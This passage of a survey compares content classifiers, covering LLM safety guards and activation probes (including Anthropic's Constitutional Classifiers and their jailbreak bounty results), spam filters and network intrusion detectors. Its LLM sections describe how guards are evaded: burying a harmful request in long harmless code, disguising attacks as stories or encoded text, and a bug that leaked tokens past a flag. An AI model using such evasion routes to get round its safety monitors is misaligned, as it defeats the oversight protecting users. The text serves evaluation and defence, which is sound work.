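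Most of these guards evaluate an answer only after the chatbot finishes it. HaloGuard 2.0, released in November 2026, instead uses a linear layer on a small language model to score every token as it appears. It signals the application to stop if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. With 64 answers running at once, scoring takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer.

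A guard that receives both the prompt and the answer may still base its decision on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested their first version on matched pairs, in which the same prompt has one safe and one unsafe answer, and it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It had learned to classify the prompt because almost 98% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so later tokens rarely helped. The researchers then trained it on about 106,000 answers designed to make this shortcut fail, and averaged the weights of the old and new versions. Average F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 72.8 to 83.6 across six benchmarks.

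Guards also perform poorly when a familiar harm appears in an unfamiliar format. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, answers, conversations and logs of software agents, and fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on them. The model's F1 score on an unseen collection of agent logs rose by 57 points. A guard that does well on chat may be close to useless on an agent's tool calls, even though it processes the text without an error.

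### Probes on the protected model

A probe reads activations that the chatbot already produces, so it doesn't have to process the text again. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on all 46 layers of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. This works on short prompts but can miss a harmful request in a long one. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens scoring +5 each, and every harmless token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is +0.2, which is above a threshold of zero. If someone puts the same request in 10,000 tokens of harmless code, the average falls to −0.99.

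Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found this failure at Google DeepMind when they tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead fixed that, but one such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, because a long text has more tokens that can score high by accident. The probe they selected computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although its training data contained only shorter prompts.

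The same researchers also combined a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes the rest to Flash. When it passed on about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error than either method alone. In another comparison, a combination of probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, though. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed on Gemini.

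*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) argues that an outside attacker cannot easily counter a probe's signal because they cannot see it. Its probe is a six-layer network on the last activation of Llama 3.1 8B, and it runs in under a millisecond. But the paper excludes the deliberately adversarial prompts from one of its main datasets and leaves adversarial robustness to future work. Kramár and colleagues tested their selected probe on attacks that a language model had disguised as stories. It missed 42% of them, and Flash missed 21%. Hiding the activations is not enough protection, because an attacker can still change them by changing the text.

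Chen points out that a probe works only with the model whose activations it learned from, and that model has to process the prompt first. So a company that rents access to somebody else's chatbot usually can't use one.

### Why word counts fall behind

A naive Bayes filter can't apply what it has learned about "bomb" to "explosive device" until someone labels examples of the second phrase. An encoder has usually been pretrained on text that uses both expressions in similar contexts, so it gives them similar vectors, and what it learns from one carries over to the other. Multilingual training does the same for translations. Attention also lets the encoder use context that word counts discard, such as whether a sentence gives instructions or asks about the law.

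Chen's experiments show how much this advantage depends on fine-tuning. The test set contains harmless legal questions in Chinese with alarming vocabulary, such as whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime. Before fine-tuning, the encoder flagged 36% of the harmless questions, while a model that feeds weighted word counts into decision trees, trained on similar questions, flagged 5.9%. After fine-tuning on similar questions, the encoder flagged 0.4% and had an accuracy of 98.9%, about 3.5 points above the word-count model. On a broader Chinese safety test, however, the word-count model got 53% right and the fine-tuned encoder only 57%, down from 60% before fine-tuning. Mixing general examples back into the training raised the encoder's score to about 65%.

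Neural guards make word-level mistakes too. Lenin and colleagues report false alarms on "coke" as a drink and on "kill the lights". The multilingual version of their guard was trained on about a million conversations in 17 languages and reached an F1 of 83.1 on a test in those languages. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards and found that they handle encoded text much less well. The larger version of YuFeng-XGuard had an F1 of 88 on all prompts but only 48 on encoded ones.

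### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented deployment of neural guards is at Anthropic, and it has used all the elements described above. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, which was designed to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical weapons.

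The training data starts from a constitution, a written list of harmful kinds of content, such as "acquiring restricted chemicals", and harmless ones, such as "explaining high-school chemistry". A language model without the usual safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Automated tools then paraphrase and translate these examples and wrap them in known jailbreak styles, while another model invents new attacks. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text and fine-tune language models on the combined data. The prompt classifier is a generative guard. The answer classifier has a linear layer that estimates, at each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer midway.

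Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, and the most successful reports mostly exploited the automated grading. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Because the fault was outside the classifier, it is a good reason to audit the whole system.

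The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the red-team result comes from a filter too restrictive to deploy. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and the computation required by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

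The first generation's main weakness was that it judged prompts and answers separately. Attackers could disguise the content so that neither half looked harmful by itself. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, and then worked on reducing its cost:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
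|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the last system, a linear probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score is a weighted sum of the two log-odds, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In tests, the probe and a separate classifier had less overlap in their mistakes than two separate classifiers did, which is why the combination helps. Anthropic says this adds about 1% to the cost of running the chatbot.

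The savings in compute are clear, but the evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. At the two-stage cascade's rate, one or two serious jailbreaks would be expected in 198,000 queries, so finding one doesn't show that the last system is stronger. The bounties and questions also changed between rounds. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade during its own bounty programme, but experts outside the programme later broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. Most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% doesn't come from the new architecture, because the old design's refusal rate was only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues ran it with their own thresholds.

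### What an auditor can inspect

A neural guard is partly open to inspection. Its developer can disclose the policy text, the training data, the final layer, the thresholds and any written reasons.

Reading the policy text, or constitution, makes the classifiers' *intended* behaviour interpretable, as Sharma and colleagues say, but it does not show how the classifiers will behave in practice. The prototype also had a constitution, and nobody could have learned from it that the filter would refuse 44% of ordinary traffic.

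Training data is often more revealing. Anyone who had counted where the harm begins in HaloGuard's training answers could have suspected the shortcut before running a test. But data can only suggest what a guard has learned, and the matched pairs were needed to confirm the shortcut. Outsiders have neither the data nor the weights for closed systems such as Anthropic's.

The final layer is easy to print because it is small. In the guard by Hu and colleagues, it has 1,538 parameters, fewer than the number of words in many spam filters' vocabularies. It also makes some proofs about the guard possible, as a later section explains. But as with a linear probe, reading the parameters reveals little about how the guard decides, because the activations they multiply have no labels showing what they represent.

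A guard's written reasons may not explain its verdict. ShieldGemma's template puts "Yes" or "No" before the reasoning, and the score comes from that first token, so the reasoning cannot have produced it. *TRACE* compared the explanations of four guards with the passages that actually made the text safe or unsafe. The average word overlap never reached 15%. An explanation that paraphrases the right passage would also score low, but in one published example the guard Octopus reached the right verdicts while pointing to the wrong evidence.

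A neural guard has hundreds of millions of parameters or more between its input and its final layer, and nobody can read off what they compute. A later section covers methods for explaining parts of this computation. The parameters also change each time the guard is retrained. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor put into production on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, monitoring found threats that the guard missed, and the company trained six more versions, one for each threat. An auditor who had tested the March version would have had to test all six later versions too, because even a small round of training can change decisions unrelated to the new threat.

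## Evidence from spam filtering

Spam filtering has the longest record of using readable models against people who try to evade them. In the early 2000s, a good filter could be a table of word counts on one person's computer, whereas Gmail now uses large neural networks. There is plenty of evidence on how accurate readable filters can be, but less on how long they stay accurate once spammers adapt.

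### Naive Bayes in real mailboxes

In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues trained an early naive Bayes spam filter. Many commercial products at the time let users write their own rules, but the researchers objected that such rules need constant tuning and give no degree of confidence. They wanted a probability because losing a real message is usually worse than reading a junk one. Their filter blocked a message only if its probability of being junk was above 99.9%. If the probabilities were accurate, that threshold would suit someone who minds losing one real message as much as reading 999 junk ones. The researchers doubted that naive Bayes gives accurate probabilities, but they found the threshold reasonable after looking at the values.

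They then trained the filter on a year of one user's mail and ran it on the 222 messages that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. The researchers read all three and found that one was a junk message somebody had forwarded with a remark, and two were news stories about hype in the search engine industry. The user had lost nothing important, but at that rate the filter would block about 150 legitimate messages a year.

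*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) made Bayesian filtering popular among programmers. Graham told Haskins in an interview that he hadn't invented the method, only a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. His filter counts the words in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages, and gives each word a spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99. It counts each occurrence in legitimate mail twice to reduce false positives. When a message arrives, the filter combines the probabilities of the fifteen words furthest from 0.5. Graham reported that it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. This was a personal filter trained on his own mail, so a single filter for millions of users might do much worse.

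The fifteen words also show why the filter classified a message as it did. One spam message got through because it happened to contain "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris", the name of a friend of Graham's. Each had a spam probability of 0.01, which divides the odds of spam by 99, so together they divided the odds by about 9.5 billion. "Guarantee", "cgi" and "prices" multiplied the odds by only about 22,000. A reader can see from the list that the filter counted words as separate evidence even when programmers often use them together.

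### Filters that read characters

Spammers soon began to disguise words. Graham expected retraining to deal with this, because a disguised spelling almost never occurs in legitimate mail and so becomes stronger evidence of spam than the normal spelling. But a word-based filter can't use a spelling as evidence until it has appeared in the training mail. *Fighting spam with data compression models* (Bratko, 2006) cites a count of about 1.3 sextillion legible ways to spell "viagra".

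Bratko, Cormack and colleagues (2006), in *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models*, avoided words altogether. A text compressor predicts each character from the ones before it, and it needs few bits to store a character that it predicted well. If it gave the character a probability *p*, the ideal cost is −log₂ *p* bits. The researchers trained one such model on spam and another on legitimate mail. A new message belongs to whichever class would store it in fewer bits:

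score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ log₂ [*p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier characters, spam) / *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier characters, legitimate)]

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th of the message's *n* characters. Suppose the spam model gives "g" a probability of 0.8 after "mort", and the legitimate model gives it 0.1. The letter then takes 0.32 bits to encode under the spam model and 3.32 under the legitimate model. The difference of 3 bits multiplies the odds of spam by 8.

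Prediction by partial matching (PPM) and dynamic Markov compression (DMC) are Markov models without a hidden state, because the text so far fully determines the state. PPM uses up to six preceding characters and falls back on fewer when it has no record of the longer string. DMC works on bits and splits a state in two when the training text has reached it often enough by different routes.

Both models also update as they process a message. Bratko and colleagues give the example of a legitimate email to a researcher about drug discovery. The legitimate model gives the first "drugs" a low probability, but it gives later ones a higher probability, so they add less to the score. This reduces the double counting that makes naive Bayes overconfident. In two of six comparisons, updating cut by more than half the chance that a random legitimate message would look more like spam than a random spam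 message did.

Compression filters had already done well in the 2005 spam track of TREC, a series of public evaluations of text retrieval systems. According to Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, it tested 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 messages. Bratko and colleagues compared their two models with six open-source filters on the public part of that collection, which has 92,189 messages. The table gives the share of spam that some of the filters missed at three false-positive rates:

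| Filter | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.1% | Missed at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMC | 0.22% | 1.17% | 14.47% |
| PPM | 0.36% | 1.78% | 9.89% |
| SpamAssassin, learning component only | 0.37% | 2.56% | 7.81% |
| Bogofilter | 0.33% | 3.41% | 10.39% |
| SpamBayes | 1.63% | 6.92% | 12.55% |

The compression models have a clear lead when 0.1% of legitimate mail is misclassified, but SpamAssassin missed the least spam at 0.01%. The 0.01% results depend on only about four misclassified legitimate messages. The test also gave each filter the correct answer after every message, and few users correct their filters that consistently. The senders had written all the spam before the test, so they could not adapt it to the filters.

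These models are also too large to read through: PPM used about 800 megabytes of memory, and DMC up to 2 gigabytes.

Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, instead used an HMM to recover the original words so that an ordinary filter could process them. Its hidden states are positions in the words of a dictionary, and its observations are the characters the sender typed. A dictionary of 45,475 words gives 110,919 states. The transition probabilities come mostly from word frequencies in a large collection of email. The emission probabilities depend on features such as whether a typed character looks or sounds like the intended letter. A faster, approximate version of the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable original text.

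Lee and Ng's HMM recovered 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8%, after training on only 160 hand-labelled lines of spam. Every state has a meaning from the start, so it is easy to notice mistakes such as "the cuban guarantee" for "we can guarantee". But the HMM processed only 240 characters a second, so a 2,400-character message would take ten seconds. Lee, Jeong and Choi later made the model smaller by merging states with the same emission probabilities (*Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation*). Lee and Ng did not measure how much spam their HMM helped catch, so it is unclear how much it would improve a complete filter.

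Detecting disguised text without decoding it proved surprisingly difficult. A logistic regression with four features, such as the number of words missing from the dictionary, classified only 70% of lines correctly. Legitimate email contains many typing errors, odd web addresses and signatures, so a filter that blocked everything with strange spelling would block a lot of it.

### The game between filter and sender

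In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a sender. In their experiments, the filter's operator gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each missed spam message and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked. The sender gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through but loses 1 for each word changed to disguise it. In practice, that loss might be a weaker sales pitch. If a message needs more than 20 changes, the sender would lose more points by disguising it than it would gain by getting it through.

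The sender's best move is the cheapest set of changes that satisfies:

total reduction in log-odds ≥ current log-odds − threshold

Naive Bayes adds up its evidence word by word, so the sender can calculate this set efficiently. The filter's best reply uses the same calculation in reverse. For each message *x*′ that arrives, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages *x* that the sender would have turned into *x*′:

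*p*(*x*′ | spam, after changes) = Σ *p*(*x* | spam), over every *x* that the sender would turn into *x*′

A message just below the old threshold now looks suspicious, because altered spam tends to end up there. A message above the old threshold looks more innocent if a spammer could have disguised it cheaply, because a spammer would have done so. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results with a penalty of 10 for each blocked legitimate message:

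| Sender's behaviour | Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | Ordinary naive Bayes | 94 | 2 |
| Adds words | Ordinary naive Bayes | 481 | 2 |
| Adds words | Expects the changes | 93 | 0 |
| Uses synonyms | Ordinary naive Bayes | 408 | 2 |
| Uses synonyms | Expects the changes | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter went from catching 80% of the spam to catching none. The improved filter is still built on naive Bayes, so its recovery came from accounting for the sender's likely behavior, not from a more complex model of language.

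The recovery, however, depends on strong assumptions: that each side knows the other's incentives, that nobody has tampered with the training data, and that the sender makes exactly the move the filter expects. Taken literally, the formula lets through unaltered spam from anyone who could easily have disguised it but didn't. A real filter would have to account for both spammers who disguise their messages and those who don't.

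Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds. The filter that anticipated changes did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium. Each side kept responding to the other's previous move, so the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

### Whether disclosure helps the sender

Publishing a model helps senders only if they could not have learned the same things another way. In the repeated game, the sender trained a substitute model on the filter's decisions that performed about as well as the filter. Secrecy therefore offers little protection once senders can query a filter freely. In this experiment, though, the sender saw the filter's decision on every test message. A real sender who gets less feedback would learn more slowly, so an operator can still gain time by limiting queries.

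The evasion results show that a sender who knows or can estimate a fixed filter's weights can get nearly all their spam past it. Poisoning is a separate danger, in which a sender who can influence a filter's training data can make the filter unreliable.

Graham argued that anyone who proposes a filter should be able to say how well it would work if spammers knew exactly how it worked. He published his whole algorithm and relied on each user's private word counts. He received a lot of mail that mentioned the programming language "Lisp" and had never seen the word in spam, so it worked almost like a password for reaching him. A spammer who read his essay would still not know the equivalent words for other people. A provider that uses one filter for all its customers loses this advantage, because spammers can open an account and test messages against the same weights used for everyone else.

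An inspectable filter is also quicker to repair. Graham proposed a second delete button that marks a message as spam, so the filter only has to update its counts. A user can correct a wrong probability by relabelling the messages behind it. But somebody still has to do that work, and the maintainers of the Sigma detection rules left most of their exclusions in place for years.

The operator of a spam filter can publish its method and error rates, and show the current weights only to an auditor, in confidence. The auditor can then check individual decisions, while senders learn less than they would from a public list of weights. The auditor should still test the filter on the assumption that senders will work out the weights.

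### The move to neural text models

Gmail added new kinds of model without discarding the old ones. Google reported that early additions, built with its machine-learning software TensorFlow, were blocking around 100 million more spam messages a day. They worked alongside the company's existing rules and machine-learning models.

Google (2023) later announced that Gmail's spam classifier was using RETVec, a component that turns words into numbers for a neural network. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *RETVec*. It takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each as 24 binary digits. A small network with about 230,000 parameters compresses the resulting 384 digits into a vector of 256 numbers. The researchers trained the network on pairs of versions of the same word, most with typing errors, so that different spellings get similar vectors. RETVec accepts any character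 in any language and needs no vocabulary list. Like the compression filters of 2006, it works from characters because senders tamper with words.

According to Google, replacing Gmail's previous component with RETVec raised the spam detection rate by 38%, cut the false-positive rate by 19.4% and reduced the use of Google's AI chips by 83%. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* adds that missed spam fell by nearly 18%. Google's announcement gives only relative changes, but if the detection rate rose by 38% and missed spam fell by 18%, the detection rate must have gone from about 32% to about 44%. Google says Gmail as a whole blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, so the RETVec figures probably describe one part of the system or a set of unusually difficult messages.

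In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024), a product manager at Google, described a large language model that the company had trained on phishing, malware and spam. It blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports a day. Users also reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. Google had introduced several new features in the meantime, so this drop can't be credited to the language model alone.

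Scammers and the companies that filter their messages now have access to the same technology. *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages* (Moon, 2026) reported in October that Google would use its Gemini models to warn phone users about scams. Google had sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime operation in June, and Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) reported that Google alleged the group had used Gemini too. If scammers can get fluent, varied text from a language model, filters may have to rely more on who sent a message and less on how it reads.

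### What the type of model explains

Information about the sender can matter more than the type of model. Sahami and colleagues tested the same naive Bayes method with different features. Using only words, it missed 10 of 175 junk messages and blocked 5 of 76 legitimate ones. Adding about 35 phrases such as "be over 21" reduced the number of legitimate messages blocked to 4. After the researchers added about 20 other features, including the sender's domain type, whether the message had an attachment and when it arrived, the filter missed 3 junk messages and blocked no legitimate ones. They thought of most of these features in one short meeting.

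A test by Bratko and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They randomly replaced up to 20% of the characters in the text of each message, making it almost illegible, and the compression models still performed respectably. Their advantage over Bogofilter, which relies on words, was greatest when the researchers also removed all the headers except the subject line, leaving Bogofilter with less evidence to use. However, random damage is easier to withstand than changes chosen by an opponent.

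The type of model makes some difference. Bratko and colleagues also tested filters on two collections in which numbers replace the words, so that a filter cannot benefit from recognising parts of words. The compression models still beat nearly all the others, which the researchers attribute to the models judging each word by its neighbours instead of treating it as independent. Bursztein and colleagues kept their neural networks the same and changed only the component that converts text into the networks' input. With RETVec as that component, average accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 87.1% for the next best method. When a fifth of the words contained typing errors, RETVec's advantage grew to as much as 15%. These tests used news, reviews and short commands, not spam, but they suggest that reading characters helps most when the text is damaged.

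User reports and retraining also complicate the comparison, because the thousandfold increase in reviewed reports at Gmail could supply new labels for any classifier, including naive Bayes. Gmail also uses a lot of evidence besides text. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* quotes Wen on combining thousands of signals with attachment checks and the signatures of known malware senders. Measuring what the neural networks themselves contribute would require giving a readable model the same signals, user reports and retraining schedule. Google's published figures compare new versions of Gmail's defences with older ones, so they don't show how close a readable filter could get.

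## Evidence from intrusion detection

Google's figures for Gmail combine the effects of changing the model and changing the data. Researchers in intrusion detection have often run several models on the same data, which makes it easier to tell how much the model matters. They have also found faults in their most popular test data, so many published scores are hard to trust.

### An HMM against a list of sequences

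*Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) compared an HMM with three simpler methods. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. The researchers recorded the order in which a mail server, a printing program, a login program and several others made these calls. The normal data contained about 91 million calls, and the intrusions included tampered programs and attacks that tied up a computer's memory. Each method learned only from normal behaviour and treated departures from it as suspicious, an approach called anomaly detection.

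The simplest method, stide, stores every run of six consecutive calls that occurs in the training data. With runs of three, the normal trace "open, read, write, close" would add two entries, "open, read, write" and "read, write, close". A later trace containing "open, write, close" would produce a mismatch, because that run is not stored. Stide counts the mismatches among the last 20 runs and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. One variant also counts very rare runs as mismatches, and a third method learns rules that predict the last call of a run from the earlier ones.

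The HMM had roughly one hidden state for each kind of call the program used. For most programs that meant 40 states and about 3,200 probabilities. A call counted as a mismatch if the HMM could have produced it only through a very improbable transition or emission. Training the HMM on the largest data set took about two months, while each of the other methods took a few hours.

At the thresholds the researchers chose, the HMM, stide and the stide variant that treats rare runs as suspicious each had an average recall of 96.9%. They missed only two traces of a tampered login program. The rule learner missed three. The HMM had the best average accuracy, but stide came close, and no method was best for every program. False-positive rates differed far more between programs than between methods. The stide variant was consistently worse than the others, partly because some long traces repeat the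 same few calls so often that everything else looks rare.

Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of data to monitor matters more than the choice of model. They ranked the models cautiously, partly because one unusual system call can disturb six overlapping sequences in stide's count but only one decision by the HMM, which favours the HMM. They also had few data sets and did not average results over repeated training runs.

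Stide is also much easier to audit. Each alarm points to particular calls that never occurred in that order during training. The HMM's states are harder to interpret, because a state that mostly produces "read" may stand for several situations in the program. The HMM could therefore accept the beginning of one normal task followed by the end of another. But it generalises better in harmless cases. If a program made the same call once, three times or four times in a row during training, the HMM would probably accept two in a row, while stide would report a mismatch.

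The printing program shows why someone should check what an HMM's states have learned. HMMs with random starting values used most of their states to model document length and were less likely to recognise the intrusion. Accuracy improved after the researchers set up one "read" state and one "write" state by hand, which left the other states free to model the rest of the program.

### Layered conditional random fields

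Gupta, Nath and Kotagiri (2010), in *Layered Approach Using Conditional Random Fields for Intrusion Detection*, trained CRFs on labelled attacks from KDD'99, a benchmark that describes each connection in simulated network traffic by 41 features. They trained a separate CRF for each of the benchmark's four attack classes.

The four CRFs work in sequence. As Ibrahim, Badr and Shaheen (2012) explain in *Adaptive Layered Approach using Machine Learning Techniques with Gain Ratio*, a connection moves to the next layer only if the current one labels it normal. Otherwise the system blocks it and reports the layer's attack class. An auditor can see which layer blocked a connection and has at most 14 features to examine.

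Ganapathy, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2015), in *An Intelligent CRF Based Feature Selection for Effective Intrusion Detection*, later built a variant of the system. They give these detection rates for the original and for two other kinds of model:

| Attack class | What the attacker does | Features in the layer | Layered CRFs | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Scans for weaknesses | 5 | 98.6% | 80.8% | 88.7% |
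| Denial of service (DoS) | Overloads a service | 9 | 97.4% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Remote to local (R2L) | Gets into a computer from outside | 14 | 29.6% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| User to root (U2R) | Turns an ordinary account into an administrator's | 8 | 86.3% | 1.8% | 13.2% |

The CRF, a sequence model, here treats the features of a single connection, such as its duration, protocol and service, as the sequence. It can capture how those features depend on one another but does not track an intruder across connections. Some features do include history. According to the University of California, Irvine (UCI) description of the data, some summarise connections from the past two seconds, and others use the last 100 connections to the same computer.

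R2L is the weak class, with more than two thirds of its attacks going undetected. Figures in *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) help explain this. The commonly used training set has 391,458 denial-of-service records but only 1,126 R2L records, and 63% of the R2L records in the test set belong to attack types that never appear in training. According to UCI, R2L attacks also seem to have no frequent sequential patterns, unlike most scans and floods. Other methods also did poorly on R2L. *Application of Data Mining to Network Intrusion Detection* (2010) lists detection rates of 10.7%, 11.2% and 31.2% from earlier studies.

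The U2R result looks much better but is less certain. The training set has only 52 U2R records and the test set has 228. Ganapathy and colleagues also report the original system's U2R recall as 62.4% in one place and its detection rate as 86.3% in another, although the two terms normally mean the same thing.

Ibrahim and colleagues object that a harmless connection must pass all four layers, each of which can raise a false alarm. If each layer had a false-positive rate of 1% and the layers' errors were independent, the system would block about 3.9% of harmless connections. Their alternative first separates attacks from normal traffic and then sorts only the attacks into classes. This avoids the repeated checks, but detection then depends entirely on the first decision.

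### Faults in the benchmark data

About 92% of the attack records in the KDD'99 test set are denial of service. A detector that caught all of these and nothing else would have a recall of about 92%, even though it missed every intruder who got into a computer. Many of the records are repeats. *A Performance Comparison of Data Mining Algorithms Based Intrusion Detection System* (2020) notes that the repeats are mostly denial of service, so a detector's score counts the same easy decision many times.

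A later version, NSL-KDD, keeps one copy of each record. Ibrahim and colleagues used it but warned that it may still not represent real networks. In their test, a decision tree separated attacks from normal records with a detection rate of 100% and no false alarms, which is a reason to examine the test before trusting the detector.

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity released CICIDS2017 as a more modern alternative. It contains five days of traffic from July 2017, including attacks that the researchers staged. The CICFlowMeter tool turned the packets into flows, each summarising an exchange between two computers in about 80 features. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists errors that users have reported, including duplicated packets, wrongly assembled flows, inconsistent timestamps and mistaken labels. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) also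 reports miscalculated features and wrongly identified protocols. If such errors occur more often in attack traffic than in normal traffic, a detector can get a high score by learning to recognise the errors.

Scores from two papers that both report using CICIDS2017 may not be comparable. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) checked how many examples of each attack various papers had used, and no two papers had the same counts. Some researchers had merged classes or dropped part of the data, and others had left out whole classes.

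Engelen and colleagues documented the errors in the data and released a corrected version, and Liu and colleagues later released an improved one, according to Zaro (2026) in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. Lanvin and colleagues showed that the errors substantially change detectors' measured performance. Zaro started from the improved version and still had to remove 384,746 exact duplicates, about 18% of the usable flows. Otherwise, a random split would have put copies of the same flow in both the training and test sets.

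Correct labels still depend on a judgement about what counts as harmful. The improved data marks some flows as "attempted" attacks, and Zaro followed the data creators' advice to count them as benign. The security team in Illinois, whose alerts included many real attacks that failed, might prefer a detector that reports attempted attacks.

### Why learned detectors rarely reached operations

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detectors based on machine learning were common in research but rarely used in working networks. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding something new. They also thought intrusion detection was unusually difficult for machine learning because errors have serious consequences, alarms come without useful explanations and normal traffic varies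 a great deal.

Mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in an online shop's book recommendations, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intruder can do serious damage. Zaro set every detector to a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, nearly all alarms are false when attacks are as rare as in the earlier base-rate example.

An anomaly detector flags unusual events, but the operator needs to know what happened and whether it matters. A readable model provides only part of that explanation. Stide can show which six calls were new, but an analyst still has to find out whether they came from an intruder or a software update. Similarly, analysts could recognise the benign triggers in Illinois only if they knew about the organisation as well as the rule.

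The evidence on varied traffic also supports Sommer and Paxson. Al Tobi (2018) found that changes in network traffic over short periods make learned anomaly detectors less accurate, and studied how to adjust the detectors' thresholds to the traffic being examined. In one of Zaro's tests, the detectors were trained on the earlier part of the recordings and classified the later part. Their false-positive rates rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, although the whole data set covers only five days.

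Warrender and colleagues had a similar result with the same printing program at two universities. Every method raised more false alarms on the fifteen months of data from New Mexico than on the two weeks of data from MIT. They suspected that the network and its use had changed more over the longer period. An HMM that fits a program's behaviour this month may therefore need retraining next month, even if its states are clearly labelled.

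### Trees and neural networks on corrected data

Zaro's main experiment addresses the doubt about new attacks by comparing two kinds of neural network with two detectors made from decision trees, which sort flows by applying a series of tests to their features. The tree-based detectors are a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The neural networks are a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in its input, and a small transformer.

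Zaro grouped the attacks into six families, such as port scans and password guessing. For each family, he trained the detectors on the other five and then tested whether they caught the missing one. In a separate test, he changed features of known attacks that a sender could plausibly influence, typically by no more than a factor of two, and looked for the changes that hurt each detector most. He also repeated the experiments on corrected data from 2018, without the transformer. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of about 1%:

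| Detector | Known attacks, 2017 | Altered known attacks, 2017 | Unseen families, 2017 | Unseen families, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% | 83.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% | 71.0% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% | 28.5% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% | – |

The four detectors performed almost identically on known attacks, so a standard benchmark would not help an operator choose between them. The random forest caught about three times as many attacks as either neural network when the attack family was missing from training. All four detected distributed denial of service when it was the missing family, probably because it resembles ordinary denial of service. When ordinary denial of service was missing, both tree detectors caught about 98% of it and both neural networks about 4%.

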